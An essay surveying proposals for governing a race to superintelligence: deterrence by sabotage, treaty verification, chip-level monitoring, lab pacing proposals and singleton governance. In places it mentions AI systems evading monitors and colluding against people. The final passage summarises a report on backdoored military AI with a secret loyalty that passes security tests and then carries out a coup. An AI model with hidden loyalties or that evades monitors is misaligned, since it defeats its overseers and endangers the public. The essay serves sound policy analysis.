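For now, AI projects are easy targets. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest data centres give off too much heat to be easily built underground, that most laboratories have lax security and that the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. Nobody knows how long this will last. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and chips to make huge data centres unnecessary eventually, so that sabotage could delay progress but not stop it for good. AI might also become good enough at defending networks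 to shut saboteurs out. They warn in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025) that this would leave only the threat of missiles, with no milder options to try first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM only has to work for some years, until governments can move to a better-verified arrangement. But if projects are left open to sabotage even temporarily, a rival who can get in to damage a model can often steal it too. Weak security also works against the goal in *Superintelligence Strategy* of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

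### Watching a rival's progress

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks governments would often misjudge how close a rival was to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that MAIM relies too much on monitoring chips, data centres and computing power. New algorithms and better use of data can matter as much, and they are much harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek used much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals to build its R1 model, and senior American officials said its release in January 2025 had surprised them.

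Arnold gives three further reasons for doubt. First, progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to track. Second, at least a dozen American laboratories work on advanced models, many of them at several sites. Third, a spy who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to overtake it, so the rival will treat monitoring as theft. A government that sees China stockpiling chips might attack what turns out to be a national cloud-computing service, but if it waits for better evidence, it may miss the real project.

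The rarer dangerous projects are, the larger the share of alarms that will be false. Suppose analysts watch 50 large projects, only one of which is close to superintelligence. They recognise a dangerous project 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 5 per cent of the time. On average they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and about 2.5 false ones, so nearly three in four will be false. These figures are invented, and real analysts may do better or much worse.

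A false report about a different weapon nearly led to the use of force in the spring of 2026. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, relays a CNN report that an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence assessment, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Forces can board and search a ship, but an attack on a data centre might destroy the evidence that the centre was harmless.

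The critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about how long a recursion would take. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that it might take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. If it takes six months, a rival that needs two months to detect it and one to decide what to do still has three months to act. If it takes three weeks, it will be over before the same rival detects it.

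A recursion also has no obvious starting date. Rendall and his co-authors think its early stages are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering. Delaney notes that a government could keep enlarging its projects in steps too small to provoke a response. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a blackout, whereas the gradual automation of research gives a government no comparable moment to decide that its rival has gone too far.

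### Would the threat make war more likely?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's country without nuclear weapons. This matters less if a few successful acts of sabotage would be enough, but it makes the most severe threats on the escalation ladder hard to believe.

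Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Frightened governments would still attack without it, and they would give less warning. Agreed signals and a gradual escalation ladder would make misunderstandings less likely, and a rival that ignored every warning would at least have made its intentions clear.

Their reply is convincing only if states would be inclined to attack even without the doctrine. Otherwise, teaching states to see a rival's data centre as a threat to their survival could create the danger that MAIM is supposed to manage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the related point that governments have to believe in MAIM before it can restrain them. The two researchers could not determine whether MAIM or an open race carries more risk of nuclear war.

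Other RAND work would instead make AI programmes less vulnerable. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that each disperse, hide and protect its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience and avoids slowing American progress. Both proposals would make a first strike less tempting, but they would also protect a country making a bid for dominance. Mazarr accepts this because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, none of which would let one country subdue the rest. If he is wrong, the leader would be well defended just when its rivals most wanted to stop it.

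### How large is the prize?

James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even superintelligence would let a state escape nuclear retaliation. The state would have to find and destroy a well-prepared rival's submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The rival could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country in advance.

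If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons would still protect the loser of an AI race from conquest, and neither racing nor sabotage would be worth a war. But Mueller warns that fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if such a strike were impossible.

Fearon also considers what would follow if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow. The rational policy then would be to destroy such work everywhere. Racing would make little sense, he argues, because no system of accountability would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with such power. Deudney could make the same argument. MAIM is meant to protect states from each other's superintelligence, but by itself it would not protect citizens from a government that owned one.

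It is hard to tell what governments think they would gain by winning a race to superintelligence. In September 2026, Rendall and colleagues report, President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that America was ahead and would stay there. A government that believes this has a motive to sabotage its rivals, but also to race. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. Earlier that year, Mazarr judged that neither country expected a sudden, decisive shift, and that Chinese experts cared as much about putting AI to use as about having the best model.

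Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. They make an exception for an obvious intelligence explosion. The United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a government that saw its rival's AI improving itself every week might take a similar risk.

### A managed anarchy

Under MAIM, as in a negarchy, more than one state can block a bid for dominance, and none of them rules the rest. But Deudney requires a negarchy's restraints to be authoritative, and under MAIM each government decides for itself what counts as a violation, whether the evidence is good enough and how much force to use. Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja apply those words to the bid for dominance instead and call sabotage self-defence. As in Locke's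 state of nature, nobody has the authority to settle such a dispute between states.

In Deudney's terms, MAIM is therefore a managed anarchy. Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotage as a way to keep "some balance of power". In its basic form, MAIM is less well managed than the American–Soviet rivalry was under the arms treaties, because it has no agreed limits and no inspectors. It also leaves out most of the world, since a country that cannot sabotage an American or Chinese data centre has no veto over what happens there.

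Deterrence by sabotage could also turn into a hierarchy. The country with the best AI may become the best at both sabotage and defence. As its lead grew, its rivals would then find it harder to stop, and it could stop them more easily. Nuclear deterrence has less of this weakness, since a small force that can survive an attack still deters a much larger one.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will instead develop into verified limits that both sides can enforce. They argue that rivals are more likely to accept a halt if they can detect a violation and stop it. This has some historical support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works, reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that the superpowers could agree on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other. But that vulnerability was hard to escape, and a government that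 expects to be able to protect its AI projects from sabotage within a few years has less reason to bargain.

The arrangement would need a common threshold, evidence that both sides could examine, and rules about who may authorise a response to become negarchy. A government that stopped a rival's project would then be enforcing a rule that also bound itself. Preparing for sabotage could make negarchy harder to reach. A government that has secretly gained access to a rival's computers will not want inspectors to find out how, so it may resist inspections that would make sabotage less necessary.

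## Verified mutual limits on AI development

A government that would never halt an AI project under threat of sabotage might halt it if its rivals accepted the same limit and it could check that they complied. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that well-informed governments would prefer that nobody raced to superintelligence, and would race only if they expected others to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, similar to the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bomb.

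### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that winning a race to superintelligence alone could be worse than not racing, even on the premises of those who want to race. Those premises are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If both are true, rivals would have a motive to attack the project, which is the motive MAIM relies on. The project would also have to move very fast, since rivals could catch or stop a slow leader, and that would leave little time to learn how to control the superintelligence. If the project succeeded anyway, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners.

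Let R be a state's payoff if both sides hold back, T if it races alone, P if both race and S if it holds back alone. If it puts the chance that the other side holds back at p, its two options are worth

holding back = pR + (1 − p)S

racing = pT + (1 − p)P

If R exceeds T and P exceeds S, holding back is better when

p > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

P − S is what a state loses by holding back while its rival races. R − T is what it loses by racing against a rival that would have held back. The first loss makes governments suspicious of each other, and the second gives them a reason to risk holding back. The payoffs in the table are illustrative.

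| Case | R | T | P | S | Chance of the other's restraint needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 67% |
| Safeguards protect a state that holds back alone | 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman's figures | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: racing alone beats joint restraint | 10 | 12 | 4 | 0 | No chance is high enough |

The third row corrects what looks like a slip in Katzke and Futerman's payoffs. With the payoffs as printed, a state would hold back no matter what its rival did, so there would be no dilemma. Exchanging the payoffs for the two unequal outcomes restores their argument.

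Safeguards can halve the trust a state needs in its rival, even if the rival becomes no more trustworthy. Quick detection would help, because a state that discovers cheating early can resume its own work. A nuclear force that could survive an attack by a more advanced rival would also help.

### Would governments rather win?

The argument depends on R being larger than T, and a government could reasonably doubt that. If it thinks it can control its own superintelligence and that nobody will dare to attack, racing alone may look better than a truce. President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins implies a high T. If T is larger than R, inspection is useless by itself and has to come with a penalty large enough to bring T below R.

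The prospect of concentrated power can also give leaders a reason to race. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on an article by Deudney and Devanshu Singh, suggest that there may be no effective way to limit the owner of a superintelligence. This would be a disaster for the country, but a president or party leader who expected to be the owner might not think so. The model leaves out this difference because it treats a state as one person with one set of interests.

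Katzke and Futerman's example shows how much a government's decision to build superintelligence depends on its estimates of the risks. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they regard the two outcomes as equally bad, they will build it. Even imperfect inspections would reverse the decision if they cut the second estimate below 10 per cent.

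The two researchers expect mutual limits to need little enforcement, because a state that trusts the others has no motive to cheat. That is true only while every government able to build superintelligence prefers joint restraint, and one election or succession could bring in a leader who doesn't.

### Counting chips

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to count. Training an advanced model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which come from a handful of factories and sit in data centres large enough for satellites to find. Katzke and Futerman would start with this kind of observation, which doesn't require the observed country's permission, and add auditors and whistleblowers.

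*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a registry of chip factories, advanced chips and data centres. Inspectors could then compare what the factories made with what the data centres hold, much as inspectors in Argentina and Brazil compare a plant's books with its uranium. They would also have to trace the chips that companies bought before the registry existed. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, and they accept that a little computing power will always go unregistered, because the most powerful models need far more.

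A count of a country's chips shows how much AI training it could do, but not how much it is doing, because the same data center can be used to answer customers' questions and to train a new model on the same day. To tell these uses apart, inspectors would need records of the chips' use that the owner could not falsify.

### Chips that report on their own use

A hardware-enabled guarantee would produce such records. A small extra processor, sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, would monitor the chip's work and issue statements that outsiders could verify, for example that a training run had stayed below an agreed size. A stricter version would also block forbidden work.

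Rivals would have to trust the processor, and they have reason to be careful. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the American National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rivals design the system together and justify every choice to each other. If that proves too difficult, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors' outputs differed. Neither bloc could then cheat by hiding a flaw in its own processor. The second processor might raise the cost of the safeguards from about 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the chip's cost.

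Somebody must also watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie would put cameras and staff from each bloc on site and examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a cheat slips n altered devices into production, and examiners recognise every altered device they test, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of detection is 63 per cent for 1,000 altered devices and over 99 per cent for 5,000, but only about 10 per cent for 100. Sampling would therefore deter a government that needed thousands of altered chips for a secret training run. It would be much less effective against a thief, who may need only one compromised device to smuggle out a finished model.

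Parts of the system already exist. Companies sell chips with security modules, and open-source projects have designed others. Aarne and Petrie think commercial designs are generally too weak for use between hostile governments and that the sealed enclosure may need a new design. They expect a basic version to be ready fairly quickly and a high-assurance version to take longer.

In the version closest to negarchy, the chips would run under a common set of rules, which members could change only if every agreed approver consented. A baseline set of rules would serve as a fallback. But whoever controls the licences that let chips run could also shut down someone else's economy. Aarne and Petrie warn that a bloc that built the processors for its rival's chips might exploit this power.

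### Evaluators inside the laboratories

To find out what a laboratory has learned, outsiders have to talk to its researchers and read its internal documents, because they can tell little from its chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower gains in AI capability so that work on the risks could keep up. His plan begins with "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's.

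An early assessment shows the value and limits of such access. In October 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company gave METR extensive access but could redact anything that was not public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

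Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this problem explains why arms control is so rare. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn how to defeat that state. Anthropic was protecting itself from business competitors, but Chinese and American laboratories would have much stronger reasons to hide their methods from the other country's inspectors.

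Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power, and that several outside organisations verify them. Such figures could reveal an approaching intelligence recursion without disclosing the research itself. But deciding what counts as research "performed by AI" requires judgement, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

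### Promises about the use of power

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what the United States could do if it expected to reach powerful AI first. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even with AI that would make doing so easy. Such restraint limits what a state does with its AI rather than what it builds. In the model above, a believable American promise of restraint would raise China's S, the value to China of having held back alone.

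A government's promise not to dominate its rivals is hard to make believable. One method is to "tie hands" by increasing the penalty for breaking the promise, as leaders do when they commit publicly. Suppose the damage to a government's reputation would count as a loss of 20, and dominating its rivals would count as a gain of 10 for a moderate government but 500 for an aggressive one. The promise would restrain only the moderate government, which had little reason to break it anyway. An aggressive government could make the same promise, wait until it had the advantage and then break it.

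Patell and Guest give two reasons why powerful AI makes this worse. A country's behaviour today is weak evidence of how it would behave with far more power. Its intentions may also change, because new people take office or because power changes those who hold it. They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to overrun its adversaries. Such a step would limit capability, as Deudney wants, though the most effective mechanisms depend partly on technology that doesn't exist yet.

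Weaker signals may still help, since rivals don't know whether AI can provide such an advantage or whether the United States would abuse it. A government that already thinks conquest unlikely needs only a little more reassurance to decide against a preventive war. Some measures, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for how AI models behave, could start without a technical breakthrough. But the United States would be restraining itself and could withdraw its promise, so other countries would have no veto.

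### A full draft treaty

In November 2025 researchers published the full text of a proposed agreement to postpone superintelligence until people can develop it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor runs above 10²². Outside estimates put the training run for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 20 times the upper limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared and monitored data centre. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

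The limit of 16 chips comes from a simple calculation. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that rate.

| Chips | Time to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years | About 500 years |
| 10,000 | About 3 days | About 10 months |
| 100,000 | About 7 hours | About a month |

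Small hidden clusters are therefore not much of a threat on their own. Large declared ones are more worrying. A government that threw out the inspectors and took over a site with 100,000 chips could break the limit the same day, and could train a model with 100 times the permitted computing power in about a month. The other members would know at once, but a month is a short breakout time for governments that first have to agree on a response. The breakout time would be longer if the chips stopped working unless other members kept renewing their licences.

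The draft punishes violations first with measures such as sanctions and, in extreme cases, allows members to sabotage or destroy the violator's data centres. A member may leave, but it must first help the others confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards. This exit condition is a much stronger restraint than any in the American–Soviet treaties, which let either side leave and rearm. It is also the provision that governments would find hardest to accept. A state determined to leave could refuse to cooperate, and the others would then have to use force or give way.

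The drafters concede that the agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and cost industry and investors money. They also see some risk that it would help authoritarian government, though less than in the present race. A coalition with the power to decide who may own large numbers of chips would itself need restraints, and smaller members might have little say if the United States and China agreed with each other.

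### The laboratories' proposals

The people who run AI laboratories have begun to propose limits themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a common yardstick. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) links this idea to coordinating a slowdown. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that typically gives the correct next word fragment a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use its logarithm, the pretraining loss.

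Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November. They proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a threshold without first showing that their safeguards are adequate. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They argued that careful companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and said that OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

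Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss and offered to work on shared measures. But he thinks loss alone would make a poor limit, because it covers only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers, which can greatly improve its ability to solve problems.

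The figures he uses appear in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index of overall ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make the same objection in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. Even so, they think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing and could form part of a wider scheme.

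Kaplan also worries that limiting the first stage would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to recent incidents. He would therefore also track the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitors and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are harder to cheat together, but a laboratory that wanted to go faster could dispute more results.

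### The White House accord and talks with China

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading American AI companies signed a safety accord. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reports that the companies promised internal controls, independent audits and supervision by their boards, but that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

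The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely, and slow progress at the most advanced laboratories. Talks between the United States and China have produced less. Amodei welcomes White House steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, taken around the time of a Chinese state visit in September.

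| Arrangement | What it limits | Who checks | Who can stop a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman's shared limits | AI capability, measured partly by perplexity | Not specified | Nobody |
| White House accord | No limit on capability or speed | Company staff, boards and outside auditors | The company itself |
| Amodei's proposed law | The speed of AI development | Auditors and embedded evaluators | The American government |
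| American–Chinese hotline | Nothing | Nobody | Nobody |
| Draft treaty of 2025 | Computing power for training, and some research | Inspectors for the members | The other members, by force if necessary |

Competing laboratories can observe each other's products and hire each other's staff, but none can halt a rival's training run. An auditor who finds a violation can tell the company's board, which has an interest in continuing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his own company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A law would answer this objection by giving the decision to elected officials and courts. But the restraint on American laboratories would then be hierarchical, with the government above the companies, and it would not bind laboratories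 in China.

Even a purely commercial agreement would concern foreign governments. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power. Those writers would probably interpret both a pause by American companies and its end as American policy.

Amodei rejects a complete pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips while it negotiates with China. This resembles the American position in 1946, since China would have to accept limits and inspection while the United States kept its lead. China could reasonably ask when the restrictions would end. The lead makes restraint safer for the United States but less valuable to China. An agreement would be easier to reach if the restrictions eased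 as inspections began, but the United States would then give up an advantage it could not quickly recover.

### Does arms control suit AI?

Several contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues doubt that traditional arms control can work for AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" of technologies that are used throughout the economy and whose military and civilian uses look alike. Inspectors would have to examine almost everything to find violations, and would learn a country's military and commercial secrets as they did so.

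Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but not for superintelligence. A project to build superintelligence would need the very largest data centres, and no economy yet depends on it. If a treaty forbids all training above a certain size, inspectors also do not have to judge the purpose of the training, which the ban on biological weapons made unavoidable. But the limit would stop medical research of that size as well as weapons work. Development is also harder to separate from everyday use than this suggests, because companies build the largest data centres for ordinary customers. If progress depends increasingly on reinforcement learning, the two will be harder still to separate, since much of the computing in that stage consists of a model generating answers, as it does for customers.

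Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military systems recognisable, for example by giving them distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing markets. This could help with drones and battlefield software but would do little about superintelligence, because a company could train a superintelligent system as a civilian product and a government could later take it over.

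Copying is a more serious difficulty. A thief can copy an AI model and leave the original in place, so nothing goes missing as it would if someone stole uranium. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can fit on a portable drive. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors can't prove that nobody has a copy, just as they could not be sure of finding every hidden bomb in Deudney's nuclear union. Limits on training therefore have to work before such a model exists. After that, control of chips can still restrict how many copies anyone runs. This helps if the danger comes from millions of copies working together, but much less if one copy can do the damage.

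Algorithmic progress weakens any limit on computing power, because training a model to the same level of ability takes fewer and fewer operations. If a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ operations today and the treaty permits 10²⁴, somebody could build it legally once the requirement had fallen a hundredfold, which would take between six and seven halvings.

| Time for better methods to halve the computing needed | Time until the limit no longer prevents the model |
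|---|---|
| 2 years | About 13 years |
| 8 months | About 4½ years |
| 3 months | About 20 months |

These rates are illustrative, but AI that does its own research could push the real rate towards the bottom of the table. A pause in training might even help push it there. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports from the Anthropic post that laboratories could use the time to find better ways to train. The draft treaty bans some research for this reason. That ban would be much harder to check than a limit on chips, because a researcher can work out a better method on paper. Testing the method at scale, however, still takes computing power that inspectors can count.

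Members would therefore have to lower the limit repeatedly, and Aarne and Petrie expect them to renegotiate technical thresholds as the technology changes. If every reduction needs unanimous consent, a state that wants to escape the limit can let the treaty grow weaker each year by refusing to agree. If the limit instead fell on a fixed schedule unless members voted unanimously to keep it, that state could no longer stop a reduction alone. But the limit might then fall faster than the science required, which would give members whose companies were losing business a reason to leave.

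## A single authority in control of dangerous AI

A single authority could lower the limit on AI training as methods improved, without any member's consent. It could also act on a violation the same day and search anywhere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known case that the world may need such powers.

### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that made it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15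 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

In the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot watch their own people closely enough to stop every determined criminal, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Motives also vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

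One kind of black ball would give states a strong reason to attack, for example a weapon that let whoever struck first escape retaliation. This is Hobbes's problem of anticipation, which Deudney's theory already covers. Another kind would let individuals cause mass destruction, for example if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. This kind is harder for a theory of restraint among states to address, because those individuals are not parties to any treaty.

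Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from using such a weapon. In a population of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each of them could destroy a city, eight cities would be destroyed even if police stopped 99.9 per cent of them. If a single use could end civilisation, police would have to stop each attacker with about 99.9999 per cent reliability to keep the chance of disaster below 1 per cent. Bostrom estimates that changing enough people's motives to halve the number of such people might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, since nobody knows whether a disaster would take one attacker or thousands.

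He therefore considers near-total surveillance. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. News of a dangerous discovery could spread within hours or days, so governments might have to build the system beforehand and keep it on standby. Somebody could release an engineered virus in a country that refused to adopt the system, perhaps to protect its citizens' privacy, so a global institution would also need the power to compel that country.

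Bostrom argues that the hypothesis adds a reason for governments to build all of this, but he does not conclude that they should build any of it. He says people have to weigh that reason against others. He accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way.

He also leaves open what kind of authority the world needs. To guard against a safe first strike, he suggests either that all states disarm under intrusive inspection, which a negarchy could arrange, or that a global institution keep a nuclear arsenal, which would be closer to hierarchy. The case for hierarchy comes from his requirement that the mechanism work reliably, even when a great power has strong reasons to refuse.

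### Singletons

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls the most centralised outcome a "singleton", defined as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can defeat any internal or external threat to its supremacy and controls major matters such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine could be one.

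Bostrom's category of "singleton" includes more than hierarchies. He allows that a moral code which everybody enforces on everybody else could count as a singleton if it coordinated people well enough. A negarchy with very tight mutual restraints might then qualify, so the benefits he lists, which include ending arms races and preventing one group from using a technological breakthrough against everyone else, may not require a ruler.

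Bostrom's main worry is that if a singleton goes wrong, the whole civilisation goes wrong with it. A badly governed country today can lose ground to its competitors, its people can emigrate, and its reformers can point to better-run neighbours. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures because there would be no countries outside its control. Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, and that surveillance and mind control might make it permanent.

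### The first AI Leviathans

Some writers call an AI-based singleton an "AI Leviathan", after Hobbes. In *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, the research group Convergence Analysis uses the phrase for a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with AI, that can stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. It credits the idea to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and to *AI and Leviathan*, a three-essay series by the economist Samuel Hammond.

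The idea of an AI Leviathan is older than the name. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes "existential safety systems", organisations of people and automated tools that exist mainly to protect the public from threats to human survival. The name goes back at least to March 2023, when it meant almost the opposite of a single enforcer. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who later proposed deterrence by sabotage, imagined many AI systems and people banding together against any one that tried to dominate, an arrangement closer to negarchy. He based it on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's argument that groups of people resist domination by uniting against their strongest members. Hendrycks warned that this Leviathan would be useless against an agent stronger than all the rest combined, and disastrous if the AI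 systems colluded against people.

Hammond argues for a "bounded leviathan" that stays under human control. Convergence Analysis warns that whoever holds the controls becomes a weak point that a malicious or foolish person could exploit. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), which Hammond co-wrote, builds on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor where the state and society are both strong. AGI could push a country out of the corridor towards a "despotic Leviathan" that watches and controls everyone, or towards an "absent Leviathan" whose citizens no longer accept its authority. These outcomes are close to Deudney's two dangers, hierarchy and anarchy, but within a single country.

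Convergence Analysis compares an AI Leviathan with an international ban on dangerous AI. By its rule, the Leviathan is not worth building if the first powerful system is more likely to pursue harmful goals than the ban is to succeed. The rule should instead compare the chance of harmful goals with the chance that the ban fails. Suppose the system has a 40 per cent chance of pursuing harmful goals and a ban has a 30 per cent chance of success. The rule rejects the Leviathan, although the Leviathan would work 60 per cent of the time and the ban only 30. But a failed ban might leave people more time to try something else than a failed Leviathan would, so the ban deserves more weight than these percentages give it.

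A commenter on the Convergence Analysis post makes a stronger argument for the Leviathan. If better methods eventually let a laptop run a dangerous model, enforcing a permanent ban would require controlling every personal computer in the world, which the commenter doubts people could sustain. A government that succeeded would have something close to Bostrom's Panopticon anyway.

### Power that needs few people

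Locke's absolute ruler commanded 100,000 men, but he depended on their obedience. The Massachusetts militia refused to put down Shays' Rebellion in 1786, and New England governors withheld their militias in 1812. Rulers have also needed officials to carry out their orders and taxpayers to provide money. Because all these people can refuse, a ruler has some reason to treat them well. Machines that fight, administer and produce in their place would remove much of that reason.

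*AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group take over a country. Political or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them alone. The head of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. Or a few insiders could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gather power until they were ready to act.

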